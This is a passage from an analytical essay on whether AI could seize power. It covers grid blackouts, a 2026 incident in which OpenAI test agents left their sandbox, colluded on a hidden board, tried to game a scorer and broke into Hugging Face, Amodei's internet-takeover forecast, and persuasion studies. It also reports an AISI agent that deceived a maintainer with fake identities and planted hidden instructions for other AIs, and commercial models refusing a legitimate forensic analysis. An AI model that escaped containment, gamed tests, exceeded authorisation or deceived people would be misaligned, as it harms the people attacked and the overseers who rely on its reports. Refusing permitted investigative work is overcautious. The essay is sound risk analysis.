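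Defenders can use AI too. According to MeriTalk, a manager at Argonne National Laboratory said at a conference in November 2026 that a new AI model of the grid had run calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. That speed could help operators find weak points before an attacker does, if utilities get access to the model.

Someone who caused a long blackout would still not rule the country. After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's power lines in September 2017, the last customers waited about eleven months for electricity. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that nearly 3,000 people died as a result of the storm and its aftermath, but the government remained in place. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) also compares blackouts with hurricanes, and thinks a cyberattack on this scale would be extremely difficult. However, the rest of the United States could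 send crews and fuel to Puerto Rico, and a country whose neighbours had also lost power would not have that help.

### How Spain and Portugal restarted their grid

An attacker who wants a blackout to last a week must either destroy equipment or keep engineers from restarting the grid. The blackout of 28 April 2025 shows what a restart involves without an attacker. At 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds. The voltage had risen too high, generators disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. AI CERTs reports that ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found cascading faults and badly coordinated protection rather than sabotage.

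Most power stations can't start when the grid is down, because their pumps and fans need electricity. Engineers therefore begin with stations that can start without outside power, which is called a *black start*. These are often hydroelectric dams, which need only a battery or a small diesel generator to open the water gates. Engineers use the first station's power to start others nearby, creating a small working grid called an island.

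They then reconnect customers a few districts at a time, because supply and demand must match from moment to moment. If an island produces 200 megawatts, connecting a district that uses 50 would suddenly raise demand by up to a quarter, which could stop the generators again. On a grid supplying 25,000 megawatts, the same district would make almost no difference. So the first hours are slow, and the work speeds up as the island grows. Before joining two islands, engineers must match their voltages and synchronize their alternating currents.

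France and Morocco, whose grids were still running, helped Spain by sending it power. Portugal restored its network by around midnight and Spain by about four in the morning, less than sixteen hours after the collapse.

The equipment was undamaged, though, and nobody was trying to stop the engineers. An attacker who still had access to the controls could shut down an island while it was small, and the engineers would have to start again. They could prevent this by disconnecting the remote controls and sending people to the substations, as the Ukrainians did, but coordinating those people requires phones or radios that work in a blackout. If an attacker had destroyed large transformers, the wait could have been much longer, because manufacturers often take more than two years to deliver one.

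Black-start stations would be an obvious target because a country may have very few. Portugal had two ready that day, a dam and a gas-fired plant, and its government later decided to add two more.

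## AI agents attack Hugging Face, and the forecast of an internet takeover

In July 2026, AI agents spent several days breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers to download. OpenAI was testing how well the agents, which it owned, could exploit flaws in software. Nobody had told them to break into the company, whereas the hackers who opened the breakers in Ukraine were people following a plan. In September, Dario Amodei cited the incident when he warned that more capable agents might soon take over the entire internet.

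### A test that many agents could not pass

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and submit a secret code, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, each meant to work alone, and gave some of them enough computing time to run for days.

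The agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet, and they found a place on OpenAI's internal systems where they could leave one another messages. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on this message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

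Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would also check how they got each flag. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. The attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its flag. This suggests that an AI can be very good at breaking into computers and still badly misjudge its own situation.

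### Two days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day, others used flaws in the site to run their own programs on its servers. As soon as a second agent confirmed that the first of these flaws could be exploited, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents active on the board during this period and found that over 90 per cent took part. In all, about 700 agents did.

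OpenAI's account is inconsistent about how much access the agents gained. Its main text describes programs running on dozens of servers and full control of one, but the timeline in the same post describes administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers that work as a unit) and credentials stolen from four regions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also mentions several clusters, along with unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

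On any of these accounts, the agents could run whatever programs they chose on the servers they reached, and so controlled them. They used that control to look for information about a test. An intruder with larger aims might have tampered with the models and software that other companies download from Hugging Face, much as the SolarWinds hackers used a supplier's update to get into its customers' networks.

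Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent the first two days mostly preparing, partly from another company's systems, so they controlled Hugging Face's servers for only about two days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

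By then the attack had weakened considerably. Many agents had reached the end of their test runs by the morning of 12 July, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and no agent had found anything useful about the scorer. The remaining agents still broke into more clusters that day. But nobody can say how long the full group would have kept its access against a security team trying to remove it.

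Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. AI had helped it notice the attack, and the company wanted to use AI to analyse the records too. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. The agents had done most of their work over a weekend, and the company has changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches an engineer within minutes on any day of the week.

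### OpenAI finds out

OpenAI noticed the attack later than Hugging Face did. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. But the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board. They rebuilt the system it was on, accidentally wiping the board, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's technical report describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

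After Hugging Face shut them out, agents broke into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alarm on 19 July finally led the company to begin stopping the tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

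The agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout the attack, so the company could have ended it at any moment by stopping the tests. But OpenAI didn't know about the attack for more than a week.

### How well the agents worked together

Holden Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of AI copies assumes that the copies would act together, and the July attack is some of the best evidence on whether they would. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and no way to contact each other, but they still divided up the work. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some agents acting as "recruiters" persuaded others that were nearly out of computing time to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' scores but teach the rest something.

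Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One wrote that they should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Amodei later described the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective", which I think overstates it, because they also got in one another's way. One complained that another agent's programs kept blocking its work and that this agent had ignored requests to pause. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were all trying to beat the same scorer, and OpenAI thinks they learned to contact one another when it trained agents to work in teams. Models from rival companies, working for owners who disagree, would have less reason to cooperate.

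The evidence about the agents' teamwork also has a weakness. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. They warn that its analysis may have made the agents look better organised than they were, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

### A network with nobody defending it

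The July agents had some luck, such as finding credentials that somebody had left in public. The British government's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability under more controlled conditions. In its simulation of a company's network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. In August 2024, the best model it tested averaged fewer than two steps. By February 2026, the average with the same computing budget was nearly ten, and the best single attempt, with a larger budget, completed 22.

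In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. In May it reported that a newer version had done so in six of ten. But the simulated company had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute said it couldn't tell whether they would succeed against a well-defended network. In one real case, the agents got into Hugging Face, which has a security team, and stayed for about two days.

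### What Amodei forecast

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, in Tom's Guide, quotes a passage in which he imagines a swarm more capable than July's, with a similar disregard for what its makers want. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a persistent botnet, a set of hijacked computers directed by one controller. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would keep growing after that if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

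This forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it could be right even if no swarm ever tries to take over the internet. Some of the coverage made it sound more definite. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) gives the full range in the headline but opens by saying that a takeover could happen within half a year. The range runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027.

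Amodei used the forecast to argue that the industry should slow down. *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards and cooperation with rival governments, and that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings of this kind as hype. His motives don't affect whether the forecast is correct, but a forecast used to argue for a policy needs as much checking as one used to sell a product.

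Security experts objected almost immediately, and *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects several of their replies. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible and very expensive, and said it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. A botnet can disrupt websites by flooding them with traffic without controlling them, but Amodei's word "persistent" implies lasting control as well.

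### Earlier worms and botnets

Programs have been spreading across networks without anyone's permission for nearly forty years. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without further help. Three of the best known show how much of the internet a worm has reached.

| Program | Machines infected at the peak | Rough share of machines |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 6,000 | 10% of 60,000 computers on the internet |
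| Conficker, 2008–09 | About 9 million, by one estimate | 1% of a billion personal computers |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 | 0.01% of six billion connected devices |

These figures are rough, and the one for the Morris worm began as a guess, but the share fell about a thousandfold between 1988 and 2016. That supports the experts who say the internet is now too large and varied for one attacker to take over. But an attacker with a small share can still do a lot of damage. Mirai took over cameras and home routers whose owners had never changed the factory password. In October 2016 its controllers used some of them to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic, and many people couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for hours.

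Attackers can infect a machine and still lose control of it, as happened with the Conficker worm. The worm made each infected computer check a changing list of web addresses for instructions. Security companies and internet registries jointly blocked those addresses, so the worm's makers got little use out of one of the largest botnets ever built. More than five years later, researchers still found about a million infected machines, because many owners had never removed the worm.

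Mirai instead lasted by reinfecting devices. Restarting a camera removed the program, but the camera kept its factory password, so another infected device could soon take it over again. An attacker can hold many neglected machines this way without hiding well on any of them.

### One language behind most websites

Vishal Misra's point that the internet has no central switch is probably the most common objection to Amodei's forecast. He told CBS News that the internet was built to survive the loss of any part, whether a person or a model attacks it. His examples were the routers that carry its traffic. Websites are much more alike than routers are. W3Techs, which surveys websites, finds that roughly 70 per cent of those whose programming language it can identify use PHP.

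On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the flaws affected every PHP installation that answers requests from the web. On the most exposed servers, a stranger could run programs with a single request. The flaws were decades old. Researchers at the security company Wiz said that working out how to exploit them was at the edge of what people could practically do, and that leading AI models had made it much easier. According to Fakti.bg's *Critical vulnerabilities put websites worldwide at risk* (2026), another company, Calif, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the two flaws.

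The developers fixed 18 more flaws on 19 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers could exploit them only on servers with unusual settings. But Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* reports a warning from PHP that some were as dangerous as the two from October. The October flaws are a better test of the diversity argument because they applied so widely and we know more about what happened next.

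News of the PHP flaws leaked two days before the fixes were ready. Government agencies in Finland, the lower house of the Dutch parliament and Edinburgh's city council took websites offline as a precaution. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* cites a count of more than 5.1 million PHP servers exposed to the internet. An attacker with a worm ready that week might have infected a huge number of them.

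That didn't happen, as far as anyone has reported. IBTimes UK's *Millions of Websites Could Be at Risk* (2026) found no evidence at the time that millions of sites had been compromised. Attacks did follow. From 30 October, some intruders used the flaws against Check Point security equipment, in some cases leaving destructive tools behind.

I think PHP2Shell seriously weakens the diversity argument for websites, but not for the internet as a whole. Phones, most office computers and most of the routers Misra had in mind don't run PHP. Sharing so much software also helped the defenders, because one team could write a fix for everyone, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, could block the known attacks for all its customers at once. The sites most at risk now are those nobody maintains. Hal Pomeranz, a computer forensics expert, expects that many embedded and unmaintained copies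 of PHP will never get the fix, so they could supply a botnet with machines for years, as neglected Windows computers did for Conficker.

Agents may also weaken the protection that software diversity gives where no such shared flaw exists. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems explains that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets. Agents are cheap enough to examine anybody's custom software, so he concludes that being obscure or unique no longer protects anyone.

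Suppose, with invented numbers, that the internet ran on 200 kinds of system and an expert needed six months to find a serious flaw in each. Ten experts would need ten years to get through them all, while a thousand equally skilled agents would need about five weeks if the work divided neatly. The variety of systems would then delay an attacker much less than it used to, though it would still stop any single flaw from reaching everything.

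### Chips for a million agents

Another objection is that a swarm would need too much computing power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CBS News that agents attempting a large-scale takeover of the internet would need scarce advanced chips and couldn't get many more of them without people's help.

A rough estimate shows how many. AI models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each agent writes 30 tokens a second on average, including the time it spends waiting. Suppose also that an accelerator, a chip designed to run AI models, can write 1,000 tokens a second when many agents share it. A million agents would then need

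1,000,000 × 30 ÷ 1,000 = 30,000 accelerators.

If the model were ten times as demanding, they would need 300,000 chips instead of 30,000. Renting the chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost between $1.8 million and $18 million a day. The largest AI data centres already had around 100,000 AI chips in 2024, so 30,000 would fill part of one such site and 300,000 would fill three. A thief would find it very hard to use that many chips without their owners noticing.

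But it isn't clear why anyone would need a million agents. On the same assumptions, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have needed between 21 and 210 accelerators. The machines in a botnet don't need to run AI either. Mirai, for example, was a simple program that ran on cheap cameras. A small swarm of agents could find the flaws and write an ordinary worm, which would spread using the victims' computers and electricity.

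The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a Chinese group used AI agents to break into about 140 targets in 11 days. At that rate, getting into 5.1 million PHP servers would take more than a thousand years. Mirai infections, by contrast, initially doubled about every 75 minutes. A worm that kept up this pace would spread from one server to 5.1 million in about 28 hours, although real worms slow down as they run out of easy targets.

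So the shortage of chips is a good objection to a swarm that runs AI agents on every machine, but a weak one to a swarm whose agents direct a botnet of ordinary programs. Those programs can't work out a response when defenders block them, though. They need new instructions from the agents, so defenders can cut the connection, as they did with Conficker, or find the computers on which the agents run.

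### Cutting off the models

Those computers belong to somebody, and Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that a company selling access to a model can watch for attacks and shut the attacker out. Attackers can avoid this by using open-weight models, but then they have to pay for their own computing. Lee said that in both cases defenders have "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

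Criminals have already found ways to get around some of the limits AI companies place on their models. Anthropic says that some malicious users switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model carry out much of a cyberattack. It works with models from various companies, but attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, especially cheap DeepSeek models with no guardrails that the FBI could see. Amazon described a campaign in which thieves stole customers' keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys. A provider can cancel a stolen key once somebody notices the theft, but by then the thieves may have others.

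Agents are easiest to stop when they run inside the company that made them, as they did in July. OpenAI had complete power to stop those agents, and did so once it found out. A swarm could survive discovery by its owner only if it already had copies of its model running elsewhere and could keep finding enough chips for them. A large model can't run on a hijacked camera, so the swarm would need data centres, whose operators would have strong reasons to remove it.

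### Faster attacks with old methods

On 30 November 2026, the American agency CISA said that it had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar agentic AI tools at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Its main finding, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, was that the tools let attackers work at "greater speed and scale" but have not changed their tactics or the kinds of flaws they exploit.

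This is partly reassuring because the old defences still work. CISA recommends familiar measures, such as installing updates promptly, strengthening logins and dividing networks to keep an intruder in one section from reaching the rest. But a fast attack can defeat a good defence that relies on people. The security company Elastic found that attackers were using stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Roth points out that an alarm may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour. Companies could let software make that decision, though they would have to accept some outages from false alarms.

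For now, these tools sacrifice stealth for speed, according to Help Net Security. Because they are easy to notice, they are better at stealing data than at holding a network for months. Ireland's cybersecurity agency recommends setting traps because the agents will probably trigger them. Their stealth may improve, but in late 2026 the agents were weakest at persisting in a network, which the botnet in Amodei's forecast would have to do.

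Speed also matters less when one break-in leads to many victims. The FBI described how intruders went through customers of a ConnectWise backup service to gain access to more than 2,250 other organisations. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by getting into a few widely used software suppliers. NotPetya spread through a software supplier and did more than $10 billion of damage without any AI. Amodei's "hundreds of billions" would require at least twenty attacks of that size, or one much worse.

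### Where the forecast stands

By early December 2026, the period covered by Amodei's forecast had not yet begun, so it was too early to call it wrong. But nobody had reported an AI-run botnet anywhere near the size he described.

Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of such a swarm "far-fetched", and complained that anyone can make up a disaster if they don't have to explain how it would happen. Sabin also notes that Amodei gave few specifics. The criticism was fair, but the first part of an explanation is now fairly easy to give. AI models have helped people find a flaw in software that most websites use. Calif's researchers have also used them to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the owners' contacts. Simple worms infected millions of machines long before that. I therefore find it plausible that agents will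 be able to build a very large botnet by September 2027.

Amodei still has to explain how the swarm would get from millions of machines to the entire internet, and how it would keep them once providers blocked its messages and companies disconnected their servers. Cleverness would help with both, but owners could still take back a machine by unplugging it and reinstalling its software. I put the chance that any swarm could command the entire internet by September 2027 at well under 1 per cent.

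Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". Conficker is a reasonable standard for judging the forecast. If agents could control more than ten million machines for a month while the world's security companies tried to stop them, they would have outdone Conficker's makers, and Amodei would have been right about the danger even though he was wrong that it would extend to the entire internet.

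## Influence through people: what the persuasion experiments found

Owners can take back a hijacked server by unplugging it, but an AI that could persuade them not to might not need to hijack anything. In this version of the claim, a superintelligence rules by persuading people rather than by controlling their computers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2002 that a superintelligence confined to a text-only terminal could talk its human keeper into letting it out. An AI with what Bostrom calls the social manipulation superpower could also persuade whole organisations to do its work for it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

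Yudkowsky tested his idea by playing the AI in an online chat, with volunteers as the keepers. He says he won three of the five games. He has never published the conversations, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the volunteers. The volunteers also knew that no real AI would escape if they gave in.

### AI against champions and canvassers

Better evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader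 moved people's ratings than the control chat did.

| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The best of the 275 people in the first two experiments still scored an estimated four points below the AI's average.

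Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, though the researchers can't say why more claims persuade people.

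A superintelligence couldn't improve much on these results just by writing more, because people's reading speed is limited. At 250 words a minute, reading six of the AI's replies takes about seven minutes, half of a typical 14-minute conversation. It would have to choose its words better, and the experiments can't show how much that would add.

The fourth experiment used real money: participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who chatted with a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who chatted with the AI gave about 21p more. However, the canvassers had to type, and their job normally involves talking to people. It is also much easier to give away a pound one has just received than to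 commit to a monthly payment.

### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Bigger models persuaded better, but the gain was modest, at an estimated 1.6 points for ten times as much computing power in training. Telling a model to fill its arguments with facts and evidence raised its effect by 27 per cent, from 8.3 points to 10.6, and special training for persuasion raised it by up to 51 per cent.

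Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This counts against the popular idea of a machine that finds the one argument a particular person can't resist. However, the models knew only people's political views, their reasons for them and basic facts such as age. An AI that had read someone's private messages would have much more information to use.

The study also found that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Across all the models, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model explicitly told to make things up was no more convincing. But participants in the 2026 experiments were almost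 as likely to suspect an honest persuader of lying as a dishonest one, so an AI that lied would probably get away with it in a single conversation.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026 the researchers went back to people from the newer experiments, most of whom had talked to a persuader about ten months earlier. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment received another £1, those who had talked to the AI no longer gave detectably more than the others.

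An AI that relied on persuasion would therefore lose most of its influence within a year, even if nobody argued against it. It could try to restore that influence by talking to people again, but nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate or whether people would stop listening.

The fading slows down. About a seventh of the change in opinion remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have if opinions had kept drifting back at the first month's rate. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and people.

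### From opinions to actions

An AI that wanted power would need people to do things for it, and changing their opinions doesn't guarantee that they will. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their own names and email addresses. In the larger of their two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

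The methods that changed the most minds differed from those that collected the most signatures. Of eight approaches, the one based on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. So an AI looking for helpers would probably do best among people who already wanted what it offered, as Cortés did when he found allies among the enemies of the Aztecs.

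A rise of 20 points means that about 20 more people in every hundred sign the petition, but the AI can't choose which 20. Suppose, generously, that one conversation had a 20 per cent chance of getting someone to do something much riskier than signing. An AI that talked to 1,000 people would find about 200 helpers. But if it needed five particular people, such as the officials who must all approve a weapons launch, the chance that all five would agree would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

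Persuasion is therefore much more useful for jobs that many people could do, such as renting a server or posting a parcel, than for jobs that only one person can do. If a job depends on one official, the AI could improve its chances by approaching that official many times, or by adding bribes and threats. No ethics committee would let researchers test these methods properly. The AI might also already be the official's trusted adviser, which would give it a different kind of influence.

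### When small shifts decide an election

An election doesn't depend on any particular voter, so it suits an AI that can shift averages. The effect on the winner's lead is roughly

change in lead = 2 × voters × share reached × share who attend × share who switch.

The 2 is there because each person who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Suppose 30 million people vote, the AI can reach half of them, and 3 in every 100 who finish a conversation have switched sides by election day. The 3 per cent is a guess, lower than the shifts in the experiments because people tend to hold firmer views on parties than on single policies, and because most of the effect fades.

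| People reached who finish a conversation | Conversations | Votes switched | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150,000 | 4,500 | 9,000 votes (0.03 points) |
| 10% | 1.5 million | 45,000 | 90,000 votes (0.3 points) |
| 50% | 7.5 million | 225,000 | 450,000 votes (1.5 points) |

Even the effect in the first row could have changed the 2000 American presidential election, when George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes out of about six million, a lead of 0.009 points. The effect in the last row would not have reversed Britain's 2016 Brexit referendum, which Leave won by 3.8 points. An AI that wanted to decide elections would have to guess which ones would be close enough, or campaign in all of them. The winner would still be a human politician, who might not do what the AI wanted.

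Attendance matters most in this calculation. An AI twice as persuasive would switch twice as many votes, but raising attendance from 1 per cent to 50 per cent would switch fifty times as many. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin, who worked on all three Hackenburg studies, makes this argument about online content in general. The most widely seen messages often reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical ones, but hardly any message is tens of times more persuasive than average.

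Getting people to pay attention would be hard. The participants in these experiments were paid, and few people would spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about policy for free. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his co-authors expect that most people will still follow little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve.

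Rivals would also use AI to persuade, and if both sides had equally good AIs and reached the same voters, much of the effect would probably cancel out. Opponents can also attack an AI's credibility. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. It persuaded people less after they were warned that it was biased against their party. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, so people may care more about which side an AI favours than about whether a message comes from an AI.

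### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade someone who had not volunteered for an experiment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on hacking challenges, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how the agent, which was running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had not been told to deceive anyone, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software.

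A maintainer, usually one of the people who look after the code, must approve changes to such a project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

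The agent also sent messages to other people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful programs. It left hidden instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. An AI assistant may be an easier target than a person because an attacker can practise on a copy of it thousands of times without making anyone suspicious.

AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and no evidence of real harm. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

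One refusal is weak evidence that people in general would refuse, and AISI says that several of the attempts came close to succeeding. People have already succeeded with a slower version of the same trick. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, while other accounts complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later after noticing that logins took half a second longer than they should.

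Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project, whereas the institute's agents were active for only a few days. An AI with enough computing power could spend years persuading thousands of maintainers at once.

### Who controls the platforms

Persuasive skill depends less on who controls the platforms than the other parts of this influence do. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-source model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the best of at least a dozen possible replies. The second model was also a version of GPT-4o, but people with modest resources could still use the method.

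Reach and attendance depend much more on the platforms. An AI working from outside needs accounts on other companies' services, and those companies can demand proof of identity or delete the accounts. GitHub helped the institute remove what the agent had left behind. An outside AI could keep opening new accounts, but it would lose the contacts and trust it had built through the old ones.

A popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. The company that owned one, or an AI that secretly steered it, could get the attendance shown in the last row of the election table without inviting anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the same AI, its supplier could still favor one side by deciding which positions the model would argue for.

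Governments could try to limit how fast chatbots argue. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Kobi Hackenburg suggests that AI companies and regulators could act on the finding that AI loses its advantage over people when it responds more slowly and with shorter messages. Such a limit would inconvenience everyone who wants a long answer quickly. It would not restrict anyone running an open model on their own computers, or prevent a chatbot from leaving things out.

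A steered chatbot might also be hard to detect. Anyone can watch a television channel and notice that it favours one party, but chatbot conversations are private and vary. Outsiders would have to hold many test conversations on the same subjects and compare the answers, and a system that recognised the tests could give balanced answers during them.

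## Switching off the network: who depends on whom

An AI that commanded servers, pumps or voters would still need working computers, and people own and supply nearly all of them. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, published after the Hugging Face attack, uses this as an objection to the idea of an AI god. It argues that AI needs electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, networks and technicians, and that in most scenarios the machine stops if people cut off its power, chips, cooling or network. The article also suggests that a true superintelligence might recognise that it was "codependent on humanity", at least for the foreseeable future, and that destroying its own industrial support would be self-defeating.

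People depend on the same electricity and networks as a superintelligence would, so they would harm themselves by cutting off those supplies. The objection assumes that they would be willing to do this.

### What a data centre needs

How soon an AI would stop depends on which supply it loses. These are rough figures for a large commercial data centre, and individual sites vary widely.

| If the site loses | It can keep running for |
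|---|---|
| Grid electricity | A few minutes on batteries, then one to three days on stored diesel |
| Cooling | Minutes, until the chips switch themselves off |
| Its internet connection | As long as the power lasts, but with no contact outside |
| Technicians | Months or longer, with fewer working machines over time |
| Deliveries of new chips | Years |

Grid electricity is hard to replace. A site that draws 100 megawatts would burn around 600,000 litres of diesel a day in its generators. That is about twenty tanker lorries full, and the site would depend on people to drive the lorries and run the refinery.

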